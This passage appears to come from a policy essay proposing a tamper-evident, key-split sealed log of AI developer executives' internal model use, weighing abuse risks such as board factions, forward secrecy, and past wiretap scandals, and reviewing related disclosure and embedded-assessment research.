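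In Greece and Italy, people misused facilities that existed for legitimate surveillance. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through a lawful-access function in Vodafone Greece's equipment. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges and journalists.

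The proposal for AI executives is smaller in scale, since a developer would be recording a few dozen of its own senior staff on its own computers. Abelson and colleagues were discussing systems with very large numbers of users, thousands of police agencies, and governments that don't trust each other. They note that many corporations already escrow the keys to their own encrypted devices, and that such a scheme becomes hard when it is extended to the whole world.

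According to Abelson and colleagues, security engineers would normally keep extremely valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police want access too quickly for that. The developer can use both precautions, because a referee looking into a chief executive's conduct can wait two days for three people to fetch their shares of the key from safes. A company that monitors internal use will keep some kind of log anyway, so a sealed log should be compared with an ordinary one that administrators can read, and it would be an improvement.

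The point about forward secrecy still holds despite these replies. Anyone who steals three shares can read every session encrypted under that key, including sessions from years ago. The company can limit the damage by using a new key each month and destroying old ones when the sessions expire, but it can't eliminate the risk without making the log impossible to open. The system is also complex, and a small developer with two security engineers might run it so badly that a simpler one would be safer.

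### A board faction with a reason to look

Directors could also use the log against a chief executive they want to remove for other reasons, much as Hewlett-Packard's leak inquiry obtained the private phone records of its own directors. Three years of someone's unguarded questions will almost certainly include something embarrassing. An ally of those directors could file a complaint the week before a vote on her contract, and the holders might find a rude remark about a major investor but no misuse.

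The triggers are meant to prevent this. Directors can't open the log by voting, a single director among the holders can't decrypt anything alone, and the referee can reject a complaint that has no evidence behind it. If the reviewer reported only what concerned the complaint, the board wouldn't learn of the rude remark unless the reviewer leaked it. A false complaint backed by a convincing forgery might still succeed. The record of openings would at least show who asked for what, and the company could discipline a director who abused the process.

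The log can also protect the chief executive. If a faction accused her of spying on employees, the holders could open the entries for the evening in question and show that she had been drafting a speech. An ordinary log would be less convincing, because her opponents could say that her staff had edited it.

At a company whose founder controls the votes, the more likely abuse is shutting down the whole arrangement. The witnesses couldn't prevent this, but they would notice within hours that the roots had stopped arriving, and they could say so publicly.

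### What AI developers have tried so far

No AI developer appears to have announced a sealed log of its leaders' model use, or a public plan to test one. The closest experiments are the embedded assessments piloted at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that independent review of a developer's internal use is feasible and valuable, but notes that the pilots were limited in scope and did not cover every safety-critical aspect of that use. Assessors who already work inside a company could check that the chief executive's sessions are logged without having the right to read them.

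Researchers have addressed the problem more directly than they have addressed sealed logs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists insiders' misuse of powerful internal systems, without external oversight, among its concerns, and proposes information that developers should report. Delaney and colleagues would have developers disclose whether they log all internal use and whether sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation. A regulator who received those answers would know whether a company kept the records that a sealed log requires.

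A developer could start with the easiest part, which is to send witnesses an hourly root for its executives' usage log while leaving the rules on who may read the log unchanged. This would require no key holders, referee or triggers, and would reveal nothing about the log's contents. From then on, nobody could rewrite an executive's recorded sessions without leaving evidence outside the company.
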